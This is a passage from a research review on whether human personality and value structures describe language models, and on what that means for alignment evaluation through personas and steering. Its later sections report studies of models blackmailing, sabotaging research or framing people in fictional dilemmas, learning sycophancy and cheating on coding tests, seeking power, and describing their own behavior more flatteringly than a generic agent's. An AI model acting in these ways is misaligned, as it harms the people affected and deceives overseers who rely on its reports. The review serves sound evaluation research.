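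A trait's sensitivity vector describes which changes in the activations affect that trait in the model's answers. Suppose the openness direction is (1, 0), the neuroticism direction is (0, 1), and the sensitivity vector for neuroticism is (−1, 1). Steering toward openness then lowers neuroticism exactly as much as steering toward neuroticism raises it, even though the two directions are at right angles. Making directions orthogonal cannot prevent this, because it leaves the sensitivity vector unchanged. The 2025 study likewise found that steering toward one trait still changed others after it removed the remaining overlap between its directions.

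Some of the interference in Bhandari and colleagues' results may not come from personality. The largest possible difference on their scale is 4, so changes of about 3 mean that they steered very hard. In their earlier work, answers steered toward low openness were less fluent than those steered toward high openness (3.8 against 5.0). A judge may rate clumsy, confused text as less open, less conscientious and more neurotic. The table gives only the difference between high and low steering, so it does not show which end caused the interference.

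When Feng and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B toward nervousness, its nervousness score rose by 84 points out of 100 and its carelessness score by only 15, although the directions for the two traits have a cosine similarity of 0.60.

### Which ends models express readily

Feng and colleagues also scored all ten ends separately, which shows asymmetries that a single score per trait would hide.

| End | No steering | Moderate steering | Strong steering |
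|---|---|---|---|
| Inventive | 63 | 88 | 96 |
| Consistent | 51 | 69 | 80 |
| Dependable | 94 | 94 | 93 |
| Careless | 3 | 84 | 96 |
| Outgoing | 45 | 85 | 98 |
| Solitary | 31 | 46 | 62 |
| Compassionate | 91 | 96 | 97 |
| Self-interested | 8 | 13 | 21 |
| Nervous | 13 | 46 | 97 |
| Calm | 96 | 97 | 96 |

Without steering, the model already scored close to the maximum for dependability, compassion and calmness, and the opposite traits were nearly absent. Moderate steering made it careless, but even strong steering made it only slightly self-interested. Feng and colleagues attribute this resistance to safety training.

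Agreeableness also fit a single axis less well than the other traits did. Subtracting the compassionate direction lowered compassion by 19 points, but adding the self-interested direction raised self-interest by only 5. The model could evidently become less compassionate without becoming more self-interested. The comparison is rough because the two directions may not be equally strong.

In a test on Llama 3 8B, the same method worked almost as well for the disagreeable end as for the agreeable one, averaging 4.75 out of 5 for "antagonistic" and 4.94 for "compassionate". An ordinary prompt did equally well. This test used a different label, different questions and a different model, so any of these could explain why it didn't show the same resistance to the disagreeable end.

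The two ends of openness looked more like opposites. When Feng and colleagues gave steered models harmful requests, steering toward inventiveness raised the share of unsafe answers from 25.3 to 29.8 per cent, and steering toward consistency lowered it to 20.5 per cent. The two effects were similar in size, though neither trait describes how a model handles harmful requests. Steering toward nervousness lowered the share by 4.2 points, but steering toward calmness hardly changed it, presumably because the model was already as calm as it could be.

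*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) extended this kind of audit to 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. It classed a trait as natural if the model scored at least 70 out of 100 on it without steering and gained at most 10 points with steering. Steerable traits scored below 70 without steering and gained at least 10 points with it. Intractable traits stayed low even with steering, or the model would not act them out at all.

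| Model | Natural | Steerable | Intractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 24 | 28 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 29 | 18 | 5 |

The table leaves out one trait that gpt-oss-20b refused to portray. All nine traits of a good working agent, such as being resourceful or goal-oriented, were natural in both models. A psychologist who had not seen the results judged seven of 17 traits of a therapist's manner to be desirable, and the six natural ones were all among those seven. Exaggeration, rudeness and making things up were among the easiest traits to increase.

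The models' defaults follow approval closely, but it is less clear whether they are hard to change, because Zeng and colleagues steered only toward each trait. A model that already scores 90 on a trait can gain at most 10 points, so the trait counts as natural even if training has fixed it only loosely. Feng and colleagues steered in both directions, and subtracting the calm direction lowered their model's score from 96 to 55, so steering away from an approved default can evidently weaken it.

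### A dominant assistant or a surviving human structure

These results support two accounts of how post-training (instruction tuning and the accompanying safety training) affects a model's personality. Post-training may merge several human traits into one dimension of approval, so that a model becomes calmer, kinder and more dependable together, or less of all three. Or it may leave the traits as they were and only move the model's default to one end of some of them.

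The evidence that models merge good traits is that calm and dependable have similar directions, steering one Big Five trait changes the others, and a large component separates assistants from other characters. But a strong dimension of approval would not distinguish models from people. According to Geng and colleagues, the research that identified the social and intellectual axes described both as running from good to bad. A model that had learned only how people judge one another would therefore also group good qualities together.

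Lu and colleagues' comparison of Gemma 2 27B with its untuned version supports the other account. The components of role space were nearly identical in the two models, so the contrast between assistants and other characters probably existed before Gemma was trained to be an assistant. However, the untuned model was given answers that the tuned one had written, so some of the similarity may come from the shared text. The default assistant's moderate position on the other components also suggests that these remain available, as does how easily steering makes a dependable model careless. Zeng and colleagues found signs that gpt-oss-20b still has an internal direction for a trait it refuses to act out.

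Post-training seems more likely to move the model's default position on the human dimensions than to remove those dimensions. It may still weaken them, as instruction tuning appeared to weaken the value circle. The default depends as much on the assistant's role as on general approval. Being outgoing is desirable, but its default score in Feng and colleagues' study was only 45, and GPT-5's questionnaire scores were high or favourable on every trait except extraversion.

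Comparing one-ended directions before and after post-training could distinguish between the two accounts. Researchers would run the same human-written texts through both versions of a model, including examples of each end of a trait and neutral passages. If post-training has only moved the model's default, the angles between the directions will stay the same, while the average of the model's own answers will shift toward the approved ends. If it has merged traits, the directions for calm, dependable and compassionate will be closer together after post-training.

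## What a poor fit means for evaluating alignment through personas

Evaluating a model's alignment means finding out whether it will act as its developers and users intend, including in situations nobody has tested. Evaluators can use personas as a shortcut. They score the model on a few traits or values, or give it a character with known ones, and infer from the result how it will behave in other situations.

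*Value FULCRA* (2023), an early example of scoring, labelled models' answers with Schwartz's values and claimed that these values separate safe from unsafe behavior. When a user asks about hiring a killer, for example, an answer that points out the crime and proposes an alternative counts toward conformity, security and benevolence, while one that gives prices counts toward achievement and against conformity and security. *When Personas Become Harmful* (2026) instead gives models personas built around the ten values and records which personas lead to harmful answers.

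An evaluator converts answers into a score, then uses the score to make a prediction. Bipolar opposition matters most in the second step, because a position closer to one end of a two-ended scale also implies less of the value at the other end.

### Inferences that need opposite ends

A tempting inference is that a benevolent model will not seek power. The two values are four steps apart on the circle, which makes them nearly opposite. Suppose they correlate at r across models, and one model is a standard deviation above average on benevolence. The best guess for its power score is then r standard deviations from the average, and the true score varies around that guess with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). If the scores are normally distributed, this gives:

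| Correlation between benevolence and power | Best guess for power | Chance that power is above average |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 0% |
| −0.56 | −0.56 | 25% |
| −0.17 | −0.17 | 43% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% |

Among humans, self-transcendence and self-enhancement correlate at −0.56 after centring, and opposite values in people's conversations correlate at −0.17. So even if models were like people, between a quarter and two fifths of such benevolent models would value power more than the average model does. Inferring from a model's benevolence that it values power less than average is safe only when the correlation is close to −1.

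*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) gives more direct evidence. It uses 10,399 dilemmas, each with two possible actions. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), which reuses the dilemmas, explains that each action has separate labels for the values it serves and the risks it carries, so one action can count as both caring and deceptive. The researchers computed a relative risk for each value by comparing how often a risk occurs in actions that serve the value and in actions that do not. Power-seeking was 78 per cent less common in actions that served truthfulness (a relative risk of 0.22). Care and protection, however, were associated with more deception and more privacy violations.

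These figures partly reflect how the scenarios were written, since a writer of dilemmas is likely to make lying the kind option. Still, an evaluator who treated "caring" as the opposite of "harmful" would be wrong about two important kinds of harm.

The persona results fit the circle somewhat better. In *When Personas Become Harmful*, personas that began with power led to harmful answers in 72 per cent of cases, compared with 38 per cent for those that began with universalism, its opposite. A single wave around the circle explains 59 per cent of the variance in the ten rates, compared with 22 per cent for random numbers. But achievement, which is next to power, had a rate of only 42 per cent, about the same as the 44 per cent for its opposite, benevolence. There were only 61 cases for benevolence, so its rate is uncertain by about 12 points either way. The circle is a rough guide here, and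 using the rate for power to predict the rate for achievement would give a figure that is much too high.

An evaluator who tests only one pole makes another inference of this kind when they find that a deceptive persona is dangerous and conclude that a model trained to have good qualities will be safe. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) tested models trained on different values with 500 harmful instructions. As expected, training for empathy or honesty made them refuse more often, and training for violence or deception made them refuse less often. But training for creativity made them less safe than training for the negative values did. Creativity was also associated with more power-seeking in the dilemmas. A test of obviously bad characters would not include creativity, because it is a desirable quality in an assistant.

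### Making a low persona from a high direction

A third inference is built into a common method of steering. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Non Grata*, gave models 25 personas based on the Big Five, both by prompting and by steering. For each trait they computed one high-minus-low direction, scaled it to a length of one, and steered with

new activation = old activation + strength × sum of (±1 × trait direction)

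The sign is +1 for a high trait and −1 for a low one, so a persona low in agreeableness is the exact reverse of one high in agreeableness.

This is a reasonable shortcut if the ends are opposites and the model starts halfway between them. Otherwise, the reversed direction can miss the intended character. It leaves out features that both ends share but neutral text lacks, as the angles between one-ended directions showed. The shift also starts from the model's default, which for agreeableness is usually near the high end. A step down from there may only make the model less kind, while a prompt for the same persona describes someone disagreeable.

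Li and colleagues conclude that evaluating personas with a single method is incomplete. Prompting and steering expose different weaknesses, the pattern depends on the model, and rankings of personas from one method need not hold for the other. Reversed directions could account for part of this. Whatever the cause, "low agreeableness" covers at least two interventions, and an evaluator needs separate results for each.

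### A benevolent model that also values power

Suppose three models rate Schwartz's ten values from 1 to 6, and each rates every value a 4 except benevolence and power. An evaluator scores how prosocial each model is by subtracting its power rating from its benevolence rating.

| Model | Benevolence | Power | Single axis | Centred benevolence | Centred power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
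| B | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | −1.2 | −1.2 |

All three models look neutral on the single axis. Model A might run a charity's accounts generously while collecting more access than it needs, because it expects to do more good that way. Model C cares little about doing good or having power. If each point of power added five percentage points to how often a model takes unnecessary access, model A would do so 15 percentage points more often than model C, and the single score would not show this difference.

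The last two columns show the scores after subtracting each model's average over all ten values, which preserves the difference between models. Subtracting the average of only benevolence and power would make every entry zero.

Fitting model A's ratings to the whole circle doesn't help either. Benevolence and power are nearly opposite each other on the circle, so their ratings mostly cancel out. The fitted wave has a height of only 0.19 and peaks at conformity, which lies halfway between the two. This makes model A look like a mild conformist, although its conformity rating is an ordinary 4. The only sign of the problem is that the wave explains about 5 per cent of the variance in the ratings.

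No published questionnaire profile looks like model A's, because most models rate power low. Those low ratings are weak reassurance if models describe themselves favourably. A high benevolence score is also weak reassurance. Han and colleagues found significantly higher benevolence scores in reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. An evaluator who assumed that benevolence and power are opposites would infer that these models also rate power lower, but would need to check the power scores to know.

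### How well value scores predict safety

Ye and colleagues tested whether their five factors, derived from models' own text, predict safety better than Schwartz's values do. They used a linear classifier, which multiplies each value score by a weight and adds up the results to get a safety score s for each model. It then compares models in pairs:

probability that A is safer than B = 1 / (1 + e^(s of B − s of A))

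The classifier picked the safer model in 87 per cent of pairs using the five factors, 81 per cent using Schwartz's four regions and 74 per cent using his ten values. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The reported errors are 9, 15 and 16 points respectively, so the ranges overlap widely, and the ranking of the three systems could easily change with another set of models.

The two Schwartz results also suggest that the number of scores matters. Region scores are roughly averages of value scores, so a ten-value classifier could reproduce anything a four-region classifier does. The ten-value classifier still did worse on new pairs, probably because it had too many weights to learn from too few models. A five-factor classifier has half as many weights, which gives it an advantage unrelated to how well the factors describe models.

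Ye and colleagues took the prompts and the safety scores from the same benchmark, and inferred the models' values from their answers to those prompts. An answer that declines a harmful request will usually express responsibility and respect for rules. The classifier's predictions are therefore closer to redescriptions of the scored behavior than to forecasts of behavior in a new situation.

The weights are still informative. Social responsibility, rule-following and rationality raised predicted safety, while risk-taking and self-competence lowered it. Self-competence was almost unrelated to benevolence, so a model can score high on both social responsibility and self-competence, which have opposite effects on its predicted safety. The classifier gives each factor its own weight, so it can handle such cases and its success does not depend on bipolar opposition.

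### Reliable factors that do not predict behavior

Ye and colleagues scored what models wrote in response to requests. Scoring models' self-reports gives much worse results, even with factors made for models. The clearest example is the questionnaire Contreras wrote for models, whose scores barely correlated with people's ratings of how the same 25 models behaved. The table shows this result for each factor, and its last column adjusts for noise in both measures.

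| Factor | Cronbach's alpha | Correlation with human ratings | Adjusted for noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (adapts to the user, engages) | 0.97 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Deference (stays in scope, withholds judgment) | 0.97 | −0.10 | −0.18 |
| Guardedness (refuses, is cautious) | 0.94 | −0.14 | −0.18 |
| Boldness (original, opinionated) | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Verbosity (adds disclaimers, preambles and offers) | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.71 |

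All five factors are highly reliable, but only verbosity comes close to predicting human ratings, and even it hardly predicts how many words a model writes (r = 0.12). None of the five correlations with human ratings is clearly different from zero, though with 25 models, some of the true correlations could still be moderately positive. Given the noise in the human ratings, the correlations could have reached 0.55 to 0.78, but all five were lower.

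The gap can be large for individual models. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but people rated it nearly two standard deviations more guarded.

A better-fitting factor structure would not necessarily make personas more useful for evaluating alignment. Contreras may not have found the right structure yet, since a strict five-factor model fitted badly (CFI 0.53), although the factors reappeared when Contreras split the data or left out a developer's models. But factor analysis uses only the correlations among answers. If training has taught models a coherent way of describing themselves, their answers will form clean factors whether or not the description is true. Contreras similarly proposes that later training shapes what models write about themselves without forcing it to match what they do. This may especially affect Guardedness, because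 developers want models to be careful and so teach them to sound careful.

The format of the question also matters. Contreras also measured the same tendencies with short scenarios, and the models' rankings on the two kinds of question were unrelated (average r = −0.07). Both kinds rely on self-report, so the results are inconsistent even before they are compared with behavior.

### What models know about themselves

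Contreras compared models with one another. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked whether a model can predict in which situations it will behave badly, such as in which exam subjects it will give up a correct answer when the user objects. They tested 12 models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, on nine evaluations.

| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behavior |
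|---|---|
| The model's account of itself | 0.04 |
| The model's account of AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| Its account of itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its account of AI agents in general, after seeing them | 0.28 |
| The average measured behavior of other models | 0.53 |

Asking a model about itself predicted its behavior no better than asking it about AI agents in general, and the largest models did no better at this than the small ones. Models' answers about themselves were more flattering, with estimated rates of harmful behaviors 15 percentage points lower than for a generic agent. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a theory of how AI assistants behave but little special knowledge of their own behavior.

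If they are right, a better list of traits would mostly produce a better-organised version of that general theory. It could still help predict what assistants have in common, but an evaluator could not use it to decide which of two assistants to trust.

Other studies broadly agree. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that stable self-reported traits did not consistently predict what models did in tasks, and that the associations it did find often differed from those in people. *AgentHabit* (2026) asked 14 models to choose the option that best described their usual behavior on 23 dimensions, such as what they do when they cannot meet all of a user's requirements. Their choices only partly matched what they did while working on everyday tasks.

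### Whether a character carries over to new situations

An evaluator who gives a model a persona knows which traits were requested, so they don't have to rely on the model's description of itself. Predictions about the model's behavior then depend on whether the persona also affects it in situations the evaluator didn't test.

*Consistent but Biased* (2026) summarizes earlier research finding that the story told about a task explained several times more of the variation in agents' behavior than their assigned persona did. Persona effects carried over from one story to another only when the persona's wording pointed to particular actions. The result seems to come from *The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026), which deliberately described personalities, such as methodical or quick and intuitive, rather than giving direct instructions like "always read before talking". Evaluators who want to know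 how a "conscientious" agent behaves face the same difficulty, since that word doesn't name an action.

Several findings from 2026 suggest that the effects of training often don't extend far beyond situations like those trained on, even though training changes the model itself. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with fictional dilemmas in which Anthropic's Claude models could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of the model behaving well in similar dilemmas cut the rate of bad behavior from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also gave good ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. Yet training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehavior in separate audits, so an evaluator who relied on the dilemmas alone would have thought the problem nearly solved.

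Kutasov and colleagues also trained the model to advise users who faced ethical dilemmas of their own. This training matched the earlier data's improvement on the test with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and it gave better results in the audits. Training therefore does not always have narrow effects, and explaining the reasons for good conduct seems to help.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* trained one copy of a model on 230,000 documents about AI systems choosing to behave well, and another copy on documents about AI systems choosing to behave badly. The copies differed as expected on multiple-choice questions close to the documents. They scored about the same on most tests in ordinary chat, and did not differ significantly on average on tests where the model acts as an agent. The copy trained on bad examples sometimes behaved better than the other.

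A model can also perform a character fluently when little else about it has changed. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that models trained to play a character did so convincingly, but what they internally treated as true changed little, and the character generalized weakly. Training on narrowly harmful examples, by contrast, shifted the model's representation of truth far beyond the subject of the examples. Evaluators would need to examine models outside the training situation to tell these two outcomes apart.

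Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, offer an explanation of when training spreads. They trained two small models on four behaviors, including sycophancy and cheating on coding tests, under 15 different system prompts, for a total of 120 trained models. A system prompt is a standing instruction placed before the conversation. For each trained model they computed

narrowness = rate of the behavior under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

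They also measured how far each prompt moved the model's activations from its default persona before training. Behavior learned under more distant prompts spread more narrowly (r = 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B). When they first trained the model to give the same responses under a "playful" prompt as it does by default, the narrowness of sycophancy learned under that prompt fell from 26.0 to 5.6 points. So what a model learns under a persona close to the default assistant is likely to spread, but what it learns under a distant one may be weak evidence about the default assistant.

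How far a persona spreads may be predictable. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compared how often trained models showed a persona on the subject of their training and on other subjects. The two rates often followed a straight line when converted to positions on a normal curve, where 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes 1. With a slope of 0.5, for instance, a rise from 50 to 84 per cent on the training subject might go with a rise from 16 to 31 per cent elsewhere. An evaluator could estimate this line for one model and persona, but would have no reason to expect it to hold for another.

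The effects of training may also spread in ways that don't match the human trait. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), all the models trained to avoid risk also came to prefer immediate rewards more strongly, a change in patience that a scale from cautious to daring would not have predicted.

### Reasons to keep the human models

Human traits and values can still be useful for describing models, because evaluators have to report their results to developers, regulators and users, who already know roughly what "agreeable" or "security" means. A factor derived from models' answers needs a definition and examples before anyone can use it. But familiar words also lead readers to make assumptions about opposite traits. A reader who learns that a model is highly agreeable will probably assume that it is not manipulative, even if nobody has measured this.

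Human scales also let researchers compare a model with the people who use it. For example, researchers could learn whether a model's advice puts much more weight on self-direction than its users do, which they could not learn from a scale that exists only for models. Such comparisons need either measurement invariance or a direct comparison of answers to the same questions.

In *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of the field, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) defend borrowing human trait words on practical grounds. They use the words only for patterns in what models produce and make no claim about inner psychological states. They argue that measuring and controlling these patterns is useful for safety and for users whatever models are like inside. This is a good answer to the complaint that a model has no personality to measure, but it leaves open whether the pattern called benevolence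 in a model excludes the same things as benevolence in a person. They also treat the equivalence of human and model traits as a fundamental concern.

The defence is strongest when researchers use a language model to imitate survey respondents, because the goal is then to match the human value structure. Models of human values also fit best in this case, as the value maps from personas with assigned values showed. But a good fit for personas does not show that the same structure fits the assistant without one.

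### What an evaluator can do

The simplest precaution is to score each pole separately and publish both scores. Readers can subtract one from the other to get a bipolar score, but they can't recover the separate scores from the difference. For steering, this means collecting neutral text and examples of the low end, then checking that reversing the high-end direction produces the same behavior as a direction made for the low end.

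Questionnaires should balance forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, and researchers should check the balance again after selecting the final items, because that selection left two of Contreras's factors unbalanced. Contreras also randomised whether human raters saw a forward or a reversed version of each statement, which protects the behavioral ratings from the same bias.

Evaluations should report both raw and centred scores. A model that rates all ten values at 5.5 and one that rates them all at 2.5 both have centred scores of zero. The raw scores are needed to show that the first model endorses power, while the centred scores show that it does not favour power over the other values.

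For every result, researchers should state what they counted as one respondent. Contreras weighted the repeated runs so that every model counted once, which makes the sample size 25, not 750. Even 25 overstates the number of independent respondents, because the models came from only 17 developers. Contreras estimates that confirming a true correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models.

Claims about structure need a comparison with random structure, such as shuffled value labels or random directions put through the same analysis. Predictions also need a baseline. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, the average behavior of other models predicted a model's behavior at 0.53, with no input from that model. A persona score that predicts behavior at 0.40, for example, is informative about a particular model only if it improves on such a baseline.

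Finally, evaluators have to check the scores against behavior, preferably with human raters. On responsiveness, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with ratings by other language models, so an evaluator who used only model judges would have declared the questionnaire valid. The correlation with people's ratings of the same kind of answers was only 0.18.

The behavior also has to be measured in situations close to the ones that matter. Blandfort and Pawar had a model generate new scenarios from descriptions of their nine evaluations, then measured how the tested models behaved in them. This was the most expensive method they tried, and its results had a correlation of only 0.14 with behavior in the original evaluations. It worked well for one evaluation, on harmful actions by agents (0.56), so substitute scenarios can be informative, but evaluators have to show that the ones they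 use are.
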